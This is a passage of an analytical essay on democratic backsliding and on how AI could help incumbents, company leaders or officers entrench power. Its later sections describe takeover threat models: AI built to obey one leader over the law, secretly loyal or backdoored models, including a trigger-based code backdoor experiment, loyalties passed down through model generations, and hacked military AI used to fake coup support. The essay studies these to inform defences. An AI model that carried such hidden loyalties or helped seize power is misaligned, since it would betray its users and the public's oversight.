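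Hungary has since partly supported the theory. Williamson and colleagues noted in 2024 that Orbán had largely avoided major scandals. The pardon scandal broke that year and brought to prominence the man who later defeated him. But V-Dem's data dated the end of Hungarian democracy to 2018, so an incumbent's mistakes can evidently lead to his defeat after a democratic breakdown as well as prevent one.

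Removing the incumbent did not always save democracy. Sri Lanka's voters defeated Prime Minister Sirimavo Bandaranaike in 1977, but her successor, J. R. Jayewardene, used his huge majority to dismantle the constitution faster than she had. Other leaders returned to office themselves: Bulgaria's Boyko Borisov resigned twice and came back both times, and Slovenia's Janez Janša resumed expanding his power after years in opposition.

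### Is gradual erosion easier to reverse?

Bermeo predicted in 2016 that the shift toward promissory coups and executive aggrandizement would make backsliding easier to reverse than before, and the dictatorships that followed shorter and less harsh. This is plausible because a leader who dismantles democracy in pieces leaves parties, elections and some independent courts that opponents can use later.

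Hungary supports the prediction about reversal, since one election ended, without violence, what V-Dem classified as an autocracy. Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* cites a wider study of attempted turnarounds between 1900 and 2023, in which 33 of 39 former democracies that had fully broken down became democracies again. That figure covers only countries where recovery had already begun, so it leaves out places like Russia where it never did. Scheppele's essay also cites a follow-up study, which found that 90 percent of such recoveries in the past thirty years ran into a new episode of decline within five years. Removing the incumbent seems to be easier than sustaining the recovery. Zhu's comparison of democracy scores after autocoups and ordinary coups is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

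The claim about duration looks weaker. Haggard and Kaufman date Russia's return to autocracy to 2000, so that autocracy has already outlasted Brazil's 21-year military regime. Daniel Ortega has ruled Nicaragua since 2007. Hungary's eight years look short by comparison, but averaging only the regimes that have ended would be misleading, because the longest-lived ones are still in power.

The claim about harshness holds up better, at least at first. Orbán did not jail his main rivals, whereas Chile's junta killed some 3,000 people. But leaders who can no longer win elections can become brutal. Nicaragua's crackdown on protesters in 2018 killed more than 300. Bermeo's prediction seems right for incumbents who still face real elections and wrong for those who no longer do, and in 2016 it was hard to tell which leaders would stop facing them.

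Researchers also disagree about how often democracies survive once decline has started. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2020), in *Deterring Dictatorship*, found that only 19 of 96 declining democracies since 1900, or one in five, avoided breakdown. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, found that 22 countries backslid and survived between 2000 and 2019, more than two-thirds of all backsliders. The first count includes the interwar collapses and treats decline still under way in 2019 as not yet averted. Of its 59 episodes that began after 1992, 36 had ended in breakdown, or 61 percent, so the recent record is better than the full count suggests. Brownlee and Miao's count is probably too optimistic. By their measure, 20 of 28 breakdowns had no backsliding before them. More than half of those 20 were executive takeovers, which are rarely so sudden, so the measure must have missed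 many early steps. They also treated Hungary as a surviving democracy, where V-Dem counted a breakdown. Orbán's defeat does not settle whether Hungary was still a democracy in 2018, though Brownlee and Miao did say in 2022 that the political system still limited him. Between a third and two-thirds of recent cases seem to end in breakdown, depending mostly on how researchers define backsliding and breakdown.

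### What incumbents still depended on

None of these leaders governed alone. Each relied on other people's cooperation, and on money to pay for it.

| The incumbent needed | For what | Where it failed | Where it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Winning, or coming close enough to claim a win | Hungary, 2026; India, 1977 | Turkey, 2023 |
| Officials | Counting ballots, running services, carrying out decrees | Ecuador after 2017, when Moreno's government turned on Correa | Venezuela, 2024, when the electoral council declared Maduro the winner |
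| Police and soldiers | Clearing streets and parliaments | Peru, 2022; South Korea, 2024 | Turkey, 2013, when police crushed the Gezi Park protests |
| Judges | Approving the leader's acts and disqualifying rivals | South Korea, 2017, when the Constitutional Court removed Park | Turkey, 2025, when a court jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu |
| Money | Paying supporters, staff and friendly media | Ecuador, 2015, when the oil price fell | Venezuela during Chávez's oil boom |

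Corrales singles out the courts, and told Gultasli that once one side controls them, the contest is over. Turkey fits this claim, but Hungary does not, because Orbán lost after controlling the Constitutional Court for thirteen years. A captured court helps a leader most when he is willing to use it against his strongest rival before the vote or against the result afterward, and Orbán did not use it in either way against Magyar.

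Corrales is more convincing on corruption and competence. Leaders who escape scrutiny tend to become corrupt, and those who choose staff for loyalty get officials who agree with everything and manage badly. The government then handles each new problem worse, and voters notice. Loyal officials protect the leader from a revolt inside the state but make an electoral defeat more likely.

An election defeat removes an incumbent only if other people act on the result. In Hungary, the National Election Office counted the ballots and published a two-thirds majority for Tisza, and the police were never tested with an order to ignore it. In Venezuela in 2024, officials, judges and soldiers backed Nicolás Maduro, so he stayed in office even though he had lost the vote and much of the government's oil revenue.

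## What AI could change for an incumbent seeking to stay in power

An incumbent with capable enough AI might need less help from officials, judges, police and soldiers. The cooperation of such people kept Nicolás Maduro in office, and their refusal to cooperate helped bring down Pedro Castillo and Yoon Suk Yeol.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how an incumbent could use AI to stay in power. They also consider generals and the leaders of AI companies, who might build systems with secret loyalties. A head of state could act more directly, by staffing the state with AI systems that openly obey the leader, or by gaining access to far stronger AI than anyone else has and using it for political ends.

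### Singular loyalty

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or a small group rather than the law or an office. A tax official follows a president's instructions because the law gives the president authority. The official may refuse an instruction that breaks the law, but a singularly loyal system would follow it.

Most orders are lawful, such as those to pay pensions, so on most days nobody could tell an AI system loyal only to the leader from one that follows the law. The two would behave differently only when the leader ordered something illegal. A government could therefore install loyal systems years before anyone misused them. The leader who installed them need not be planning a coup, since any leader would like instructions carried out promptly.

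Forethought expects lawmakers, the press and the public to press for government AI that follows the law, but gives three reasons they might fail. Leaders have authority over the institutions that buy the systems. It is hard to specify what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. And an emergency can rush the decision. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an army facing a rival power buys robots trained to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, and nobody specifies which comes first.

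Replacing even some of the people a leader relies on with machines could help the leader. Suppose a plan needs 60 people, each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. The chance that everyone complies is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. It rises to 21 percent if machines replace 30 of the 60, and to 60 percent if they replace 50. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because real refusals spread from person to person and one is rarely enough to stop a plan. Forethought makes a similar point about armies, noting that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when other units stayed out of the way.

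AI could also help rulers after they take power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if obedient AI performed the state's key functions. A ruler who could replace allies with AI would also face a much lower risk of a coup.

### Privileged access to strong AI

In another of Forethought's scenarios, this one without robots, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under one agency, citing national security, and gains sole use of a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion and law. The ruling party wins landslides, prosecutors selectively pursue its opponents, and the government uses a manufactured emergency to justify special powers. Eventually the leader dissolves the legislature and meets no effective resistance. The sequence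 resembles Venezuela's, with years of aggrandizement followed by a self-coup.

Finding gaps in constitutional safeguards and drafting laws to exploit them takes skill, and Fidesz reportedly hired law firms to do it. Strong AI could make this work much cheaper. It could equally help an opposition party or a court work out how rules that look harmless separately would operate together, so the danger depends mainly on how unequal access is. At present a government and its opponents can buy nearly the same models, although AI companies keep some stronger ones to themselves.

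In April 2025 Forethought judged AI too limited to help much with a coup. That judgement is out of date for research, drafting and analysis, but it still holds for physical force. By December 2026 the strongest systems, working alone or in large teams, could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They still made mistakes in ordinary professional work, and their developers could not fully control or monitor them. No robot could take over the general work of a soldier or police officer.

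### Officials

AI could take over much of civil servants' desk work, such as deciding claims, choosing whom to inspect and drafting rules. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes the checks that might disappear along with the staff. American officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and may face prosecution under a later president if they break it. They also have their own convictions, and some leak information. The public learned of the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib from insiders, whereas a government would build its AI systems to keep secrets.

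AI could also let an incumbent carry out a policy before courts can block it. A judge has time to stop a policy that takes officials months to carry out, but if software completes it overnight, the judge may only be able to award damages.

The best-documented American example involves the federal workforce. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed employees an offer of deferred resignation. According to Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify the replies and later used AI to assess whether employees' weekly work was essential. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, warns that the same technique could detect dissent, but does not report that anyone has used it for that.

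Rozenshtein also reports that federal uses of generative AI increased ninefold in a year. Even so, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had "yet to fundamentally transform" the executive branch.

Rozenshtein imagines a larger, still speculative change, in which a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts checks every memo against the president's likely wishes. The president would then in effect have an opinion on every wetlands permit and food label. This could make government more responsive to voters, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it could have benefits. It could also spare an incumbent the bad management that Corrales blames on choosing staff for loyalty, provided the systems gave the leader bad news.

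Forethought is most concerned about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Officials in Georgia and Arizona refused to overturn an election result in 2020, which an AI system built to follow the president's instructions would have had no reason to do.

### Soldiers and police

Forethought worries most about armed robots and drones that could seize a capital without soldiers. In 2024, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told his reinforcements to stop short of South Korea's National Assembly. Autonomous vehicles would have stopped there only if their designers had prepared them for such an order.

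Militaries already use AI for some narrow tasks. Rozenshtein reports that with Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing video, 20 people can do work that used to take 2,000. An AI-controlled F-16 has fought human pilots in mock dogfights. These systems reduce the need for analysts and perhaps pilots. But a self-coup depends on people who can hold buildings, make arrests and confront crowds, and a robot force that could do this is still speculative.

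*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It says "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because AI agents feel no honour or willingness to sacrifice, a state cannot jail them, and enemies can hack them. The point about feelings is weak, because a ruler needs obedience, whatever produces it. The point about hacking is stronger. Forethought itself treats the hacking of military AI as a route to a coup, and notes that one flaw shared by many systems could expose most of an automated army at once. A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would depend less on officers and more on whoever built and secured the machines.

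### Informants

East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. AI can already do part of their work by searching more camera footage, location data and messages than people would have time to review. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, lowers their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for them, but does not create them.

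Elected governments use such tools too. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) includes case studies of facial recognition in Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom, and of spyware in Poland, Greece, Mexico and El Salvador, among other countries. Spyware can work without AI, but AI makes it easier to sort through the data spyware collects.

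The US government's deportation campaign relies increasingly on surveillance tools, Ozturk (2026) reports in *How the AI Surveillance Dragnet Is Powering Mass Deportation*. Critics from different political traditions fear that the same tools will be used against the government's opponents. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, Epstein (2026) says federal agencies are combining personal data in huge databases and can track people at protests. In *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Bondank (2026) says a private network of licence-plate cameras can now track dissenters. The last two are advocacy pieces, and they are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often officials have used them against critics.

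Little is known about how such surveillance affects an incumbent's hold on power, partly because intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, as Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* points out. Two European cases suggest that it does not guarantee that an incumbent will stay in power. In 2019, under Poland's Law and Justice government, someone used the Pegasus spyware to hack the phone of the main opposition party's campaign chief. Law and Justice won that year but lost in 2023. In March 2025 Orbán's majority banned the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify attendees. More than 100,000 people marched that June, the police decided not to fine them, and Orbán lost the next election. The threat might have worked better against a small protest, where each person runs a greater risk.

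Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better engineering cannot remove a basic limit on predicting who will become a threat. A regime has to choose how suspicious a person must look before the system flags them. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are serious organizers. A sensitive setting that catches 90 percent of the organizers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else produces 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, which angers many innocent people. A stricter setting that catches half the organizers and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else produces only about 5,000 false flags, but it leaves 500 organizers free to act.

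Anastasopoulos and Lian say that China swings between the two errors. Beijing judges local officials by how well they prevent unrest, so the officials crack down too widely, and Beijing loosens controls after a backlash. Their example is the end of the "zero Covid" policy in December 2022, after nationwide protests. This is imperfect evidence, because the lockdowns were mainly a public health measure and economic strain might have ended them anyway.

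The limit may also matter less than it seems. Language models can examine 100,000 flagged people in more detail, which no secret police had the resources to do, and a ruler with a loyal automated police force might worry less about backlash. A leader also doesn't need prediction to find the most dangerous rivals, just as Erdoğan didn't need it to identify Ekrem İmamoğlu.

Small groups of people who know and trust each other are harder to watch. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI-run accounts gain the trust of activists and join their private chats.

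### Propagandists

AI can write a government's messages, adapt them to different audiences and post them in enormous quantities. Rozenshtein describes leaked documents, published in August 2025, about a "Smart Propaganda System" built by the Chinese company GoLaxy. The system monitors millions of posts a day and generates replies meant to look authentic. Rozenshtein writes that the Chinese government used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. This account is evidence that such systems exist, but not that they changed many people's minds.

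Rozenshtein adds that American law would do little to stop a president from doing the same at home, because the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech. Until now, the cost of staff has limited how much of this speech the government could produce.

Forethought goes further and imagines messaging persuasive enough to produce landslides. Hungary gives reason to doubt this, since Péter Magyar won despite the government's dominance of the media. Better propaganda might have saved Orbán, but it would have had to outweigh corruption and failing public services, which people could see for themselves. Opponents can also use AI to write messages, so an incumbent would need much better AI, or control of the platforms, to gain a lasting advantage.

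### Workers who could strike

A strike can hurt even a government that controls the courts and the police, though Chávez outlasted Venezuela's oil shutdown. Forethought argues that AI and robots could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective by doing the strikers' work.

AI can already do some office work, which weakens the position of some staff. It cannot run a port, a hospital or an oilfield without people, and the idea that robots could replace them is the most speculative part of the argument. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could lower this to less than $1, but the cost matters only once robots can do the work.

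AI could also weaken citizens by making the government less dependent on their taxes. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable for this reason. If most tax revenue came from a few AI companies, a ruler could more easily neglect everyone else. But AI revenue might be as unreliable as the oil money that ran short for Correa.

### Proposed safeguards

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the person giving the orders insists. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says governments should verify that agents will obey the law before entrusting them with state power. The idea is at an early stage, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls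 it only a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

A law-following AI system would be a much better safeguard against self-coups than against executive aggrandizement. Fujimori plainly had no power to dissolve Peru's Senate, so such a system should have refused to help him. Most of Orbán's changes were valid laws, and the system would have carried them out. In Venezuela in 2017, the Supreme Court sided with Maduro, so a system that deferred to judges would have sided with him too.

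Somebody therefore has to decide what an AI system should do when the law is disputed, and Forethought finds a problem with each option. If the system follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it always defers to a court or committee, that body could use it to seize power. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may accept a loophole that no sensible judge would. Forethought recommends testing systems on as many strange and disputed cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

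Another proposal is to divide control so that no one person commands enough military AI to stage a coup. Different officers could each control a small group of machines, or large operations could require several people's approval. Forethought also suggests buying from several developers, fitting off-switches that do not depend on the AI, and perhaps banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Using several developers matters because copies of one model tend to act alike. Some of Yoon's soldiers obeyed and others stalled, but the machines in an army that ran on a single model might all obey or all refuse.

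Logs and audits would let outsiders see what officials had asked AI systems to do. Forethought wants developers to record sensitive uses, review them for patterns and give independent auditors access to training data. O'Keefe and colleagues' article on the executive branch leaves open whether government AI could report abuses to Congress or comply with court orders automatically. Rozenshtein suggests a new inspector general for AI but warns that agencies can capture their own watchdogs. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did in 2025, so auditors who answer to a legislature or a court would offer more protection.

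### Safeguards in use

Published rules for model behaviour are the most widely adopted of these safeguards. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec", and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models. In the version of its constitution released in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately. Such rules constrain only the models trained on them. A government can adapt an openly available model and run it on its own computers, and Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped officials from using Llama.

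Forethought also placed some hope in contracts, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested this. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

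Courts have split over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. A federal judge in California blocked one in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) and Bot Mutiny. The majority found ample support for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk. The technology trade association CCIA says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what may count as a risk.

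Anthropic kept its terms, so Forethought was right in a narrow sense, but the terms did not prevent the Pentagon from seeking other suppliers. MeriTalk reports that by June the department had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology. Contract limits can restrain a government only if every capable supplier insists on them. It is also reasonable to object to relying on them at all, since it is not obvious that a private company should decide which lawful actions an elected government may take.

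Laws would bind every supplier, but they too have gaps. The European Union's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places but does not cover national security. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill that would keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). A 2012 Pentagon directive already called for human judgement over the use of force, but the department can change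 it without asking Congress.

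## Whether AI-assisted entrenchment would more likely start with an incumbent

A president, a general or the head of an AI company could each try to use AI to take power permanently. The argument that such a person would most likely start as an incumbent has four premises:

1. Elected incumbents began most recent democratic breakdowns.
2. An incumbent already has lawful command of the army, the police, the agencies and government purchasing, and so can bring in loyal AI openly.
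3. People who refused orders have often stopped incumbents, and AI could reduce the need for such people.
4. Officers and company leaders each lack one of the incumbent's advantages.

"Most likely" could mean that incumbents are a likelier starting point than any other single group, or likelier than all other groups combined. The claim is informative only if "start" refers to the position a person held when the bid for power began, because everyone who entrenches themselves holds office by the time their rule becomes permanent. For example, a general who took power in an ordinary coup and automated the police years later would already be an incumbent when AI made his rule permanent.

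Worldwide, it is easy to defend the claim that AI-assisted entrenchment would more likely start with an incumbent, because the rulers of the 92 autocracies V-Dem counts already have much of what they would need. Davidson told Filan that China and Russia are at very great risk because their leaders have already done at least half the work of entrenching themselves. The claim is harder to defend for democracies, especially the United States, which is old, rich and home to the leading AI companies.

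### What past breakdowns can show

Elected incumbents probably began most recent democratic breakdowns, although estimates of their share range from about two-fifths to more than three-quarters, depending on periods and definitions. None of those breakdowns happened in a country that builds the strongest AI systems. Older democracies are much safer than younger ones from military coups but apparently not from takeovers by incumbents, which gives some support to the view that AI-assisted entrenchment would more likely start with an incumbent. The risk from incumbents could still be very small.

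Incumbents' past share of democratic breakdowns predicts their future share only if AI raises the risk of every kind of breakdown by the same factor. Suppose a democracy has a 0.7 percent chance each year of being ended by its incumbent and a 0.3 percent chance of being ended by a military coup. If AI doubles both risks, the incumbent's share stays at 70 percent.

This calculation does not work for company leaders, because none has ever taken over an established democracy, and doubling a risk of zero still gives zero. The nearest precedent Davidson gives is the "banana republic", where an American fruit company helped to arrange a coup in a poor country. If AI created a new risk from company leaders of 0.4 percent a year, incumbents would account for only half the total risk. They would remain the largest source of risk until the new risk passed 0.7 percent a year.

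The historical record is more useful as evidence about motive. About one in four of the leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018 tried to get around it. Researchers have no comparable list of company leaders who tried to take over a state. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says he does not think anyone at the leading AI companies is explicitly planning a coup today. But motives can change with opportunity, and no company leader has yet had the means to take over a state.

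### Command of the state and its limits

The argument that AI-assisted entrenchment would more likely start with an incumbent usually leaves out that an incumbent's lawful command belongs to the office. Davidson thinks it might be legal in the United States to program military robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief, even if this went against the intent of the Constitution. But a robot programmed this way would also obey the next president. To entrench one person, it would have to keep obeying that person after the term ended, or help stop the term from ending.

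Making AI systems loyal to a named individual is much harder to justify in public than making them loyal to an office. The difference matters least in a disputed election, when two people claim the presidency and the systems have to treat one of them as commander-in-chief.

Legislatures and courts also have some control over what a government buys. The best recent test of that control is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. The Pentagon demanded all lawful uses, which is far less than demanding an AI loyal to one person. The judge who ruled for Anthropic in August found that the government had retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*,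 2026).

The appeals court that upheld a parallel measure in September went further. Reuters quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The two courts disagreed about whether the government may punish a supplier, but neither stopped the Pentagon from buying AI with fewer limits, which is the power an incumbent would need.

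*Conflict of Interest*, an essay by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman for the Foundation for American Innovation, describes how much leverage the American executive has over AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The executive also controls export licences for AI chips and can bring antitrust cases. Companies might therefore tilt their models towards the executive's wishes without being asked.

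Dillingham and colleagues also identify a conflict of interest in testing. Every institution now able to check models for hidden loyalties is part of the executive branch. Those agencies have good reason to look for AI that favours its developer, but little reason to look for AI that favours the president. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent technical team to test for both.

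Some measures that protect a state from its suppliers would also make an incumbent stronger. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that armed forces keep every model replaceable and put rules on escalation and authorization into their own systems instead of relying on the supplier's. This is sensible protection against a company that wants to control an army, but it would also let an incumbent quickly replace a supplier that refuses an order.

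An incumbent does not have to wait for better AI to start. *From Democracies to Autocracies* finds that the features of AI systems that assist authoritarian practices, such as centralized data and gaps in oversight, occur in both democracies and autocracies and do not depend on highly accurate or advanced systems. So the premise about lawful command is strongest where the legislature does not use its control over spending, and it holds better for the incumbent's early steps than for the final one.

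### The people who refuse

Soldiers and officials who stalled or refused to cooperate helped defeat South Korea's 2024 self-coup. Such cases support the idea that AI could remove this obstacle, but they are less common than one would expect from this argument. More than four in five recorded self-coup attempts by elected leaders have succeeded, so if AI had made every attempt succeed, the number of successes would have risen by less than a quarter.

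AI could have a larger effect on leaders who never attempt a self-coup because they expect their officers to refuse. Suppose that for every ten leaders who attempt one, eight succeed, and another twenty would try if they trusted their officers. Machines that guaranteed success to all thirty would raise the number of successful self-coups from eight to thirty. This argument depends on how many leaders are deterred in this way, which researchers cannot observe.

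Officials' refusals also matter less in slow takeovers. Viktor Orbán's officials carried out his laws for 16 years before voters removed him. More obedient officials would have helped him only if he had decided to defy the election result.

An incumbent would not have to replace every soldier. Davidson relies here on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side, and so act on their guess about what other soldiers will do. A tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing in the confusion. A fast vote in parliament or a fast court ruling can help defenders by changing soldiers' guesses about who will win, as happened in Guatemala in 1993.

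Courts, journalists and opposition parties can also use AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that AI tools might help large numbers of people coordinate and make the majority more powerful than it has ever been. She said the tools would also help plotters coordinate.

The two sides would still be unequal in some respects. Davidson notes that opponents cannot load their own software onto the government's robots, and that an AI system working for them has none of an agency's legal powers. Their AI could investigate, advise and persuade, which might be enough to win an election but would not be enough to hold a building against armed machines.

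### Company leaders and secret loyalties

Company leaders and officers do lack something that an incumbent has. Each of them also has an advantage that an incumbent lacks.

| Starting point | Advantages | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Lawful command of forces, agencies and purchasing | The strongest AI, unless a developer supplies it; often, time before a term ends |
| Company leader | First access to the strongest AI; no elections or term limits | Legal authority and armed force |
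| Senior officer | Direct control of armed force | Authority over civilian agencies; public legitimacy |
| Head of state allied with a developer | Lawful command and the strongest AI | A reason for the partners to trust each other |

A company leader could make up for the lack of armed force by giving AI models secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) says that a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who use or audit it. This actor, called the principal, could be an executive, a corporation or a state. A narrow secret loyalty might make the model insert one security flaw when it sees a certain password, while a broad one would make it look for chances to help the principal in every task.

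Forethought describes how a secret loyalty could spread through generations of AI models. An AI company's chief executive replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive, then orders those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal too. Each generation does the same to the next. The company's models later design or run military systems, which pass their security tests and wait to act. No human except the chief executive would need to know about the loyalty.

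Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a model produced safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added security flaws if the prompt gave it as 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. According to the research agenda, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow secret loyalties into openly available models. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from ordinary ones, even after learning the broad structure of the loyalty.

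In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. The case shows that a deployed model can favour its maker without any published rule telling it to, but not that anyone planned this. The research agenda leaves open whether current methods can produce the broad loyalty that a takeover would probably require.

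*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a 2026 essay, identifies company leaders and states as the most worrying principals. It argues that a catastrophe would require the model to learn the loyalty its principal intended, hide it from everyone else, and have both the ability and the position to act on it. It predicts that an attacker would wait until AI systems can train their successors without human help. Even then, the loyalty would have to survive further training. If an attacker inserted it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the last three months might erase it unless the attacker had also taught the model to resist correction.

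The same essay argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than goals a model acquires by accident. The attacker probably has to explain the plan to an AI researcher in plain language, so a company can look for it in people's messages. The list of likely principals is short, with perhaps 25 high-priority names. One person is also unlikely to corrupt every company's models, so a government could have models from several companies check one another. That last defence fails if one company moves far ahead of the others, which the essay describes as more likely than not.

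Davidson adds obstacles that the incumbent does not face. A company might keep a copy of the model, and a new test could expose its secret loyalty five years later. Armies will also use hundreds of specialized systems, and making them all secretly loyal to the same person or group may be very hard. Filan argues that a chief executive may also be deterred, because someone who has learned that a model can hide its loyalties has reason to fear that it is hiding goals of its own. Davidson partly accepts this, but replies that a company already willing to deploy the model might not see much extra danger in making it loyal.

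Unlike a company leader, a president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step, and so can try more often. If a president had a 10 percent chance each year of getting loyal AI systems into a key agency, and each failure meant only a lost vote or lawsuit, the chance of at least one success over eight years would be 57 percent. A company leader whom auditors catch once will probably go to prison.

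Acting openly also has a drawback. The 2026 conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, whereas people design secret ones to escape all three. The advantage of acting openly is therefore largest where scrutiny has already weakened. The conflict of interest that Dillingham and colleagues describe also suggests that a US president would have an advantage over a company. A disloyal company would face a motivated executive branch with intelligence agencies and prosecutors, while a disloyal president would face a legislature and courts that lack such means.

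Company leaders might also gain power without overthrowing anyone. Hadshar describes a future United States in which elections continue, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties pick candidates. Most people have no work and vote for whoever offers the best benefits, while a small group of company leaders decides foreign policy and investment.

In a 2026 survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, 75 percent expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, and almost 70 percent thought leading AI companies would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. Leverage over a state is much less than control of it. Hadshar's scenario resembles elite collusion more than a takeover because no single ruler becomes permanent, so a count of entrenched rulers would not include it.

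*Algorithmic A-Legality* takes this idea furthest, arguing that the power of autonomous AI does not come from the state at all, and that the state shrinks as companies such as Palantir move into health care, taxation and defence. If so, an incumbent would be trying to capture a state of declining value. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is evidence against this for now, because by Anthropic's own account the government could cost it, a leading company, billions of dollars in lost business.

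### Officers with automated forces

Military coups became rare in established democracies mainly because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who commanded machines would not have to persuade troops. Soldiers who seize a state also need civilians to run it. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. With capable enough AI, a junta might replace the people who stopped cooperating.

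The officers' route may not need robots. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officers with access to the strongest hacking tools break into it and use it to tell every commander at once that a coup already has broad support. The commanders stand aside, which fits Singh's account of how soldiers choose sides.

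Officers are nonetheless in a weaker position than a president in two ways. Automated forces would obey whomever their designers put in command. In a democracy, a civilian head of state usually has the best claim to that role, so an officer would have to defeat a command system that a president would only have to misuse. Officers also cannot openly ask for machines loyal to themselves. Hacking tools could narrow this gap, but a head of state could use them too. In another Forethought scenario, a president hacks the country's own automated forces, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

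An incumbent can also begin now, using AI systems that sort files, screen people and draft orders. A general's coup against an alert government would probably need machines that can hold streets and buildings, which do not exist yet.

### A head of state and a developer together

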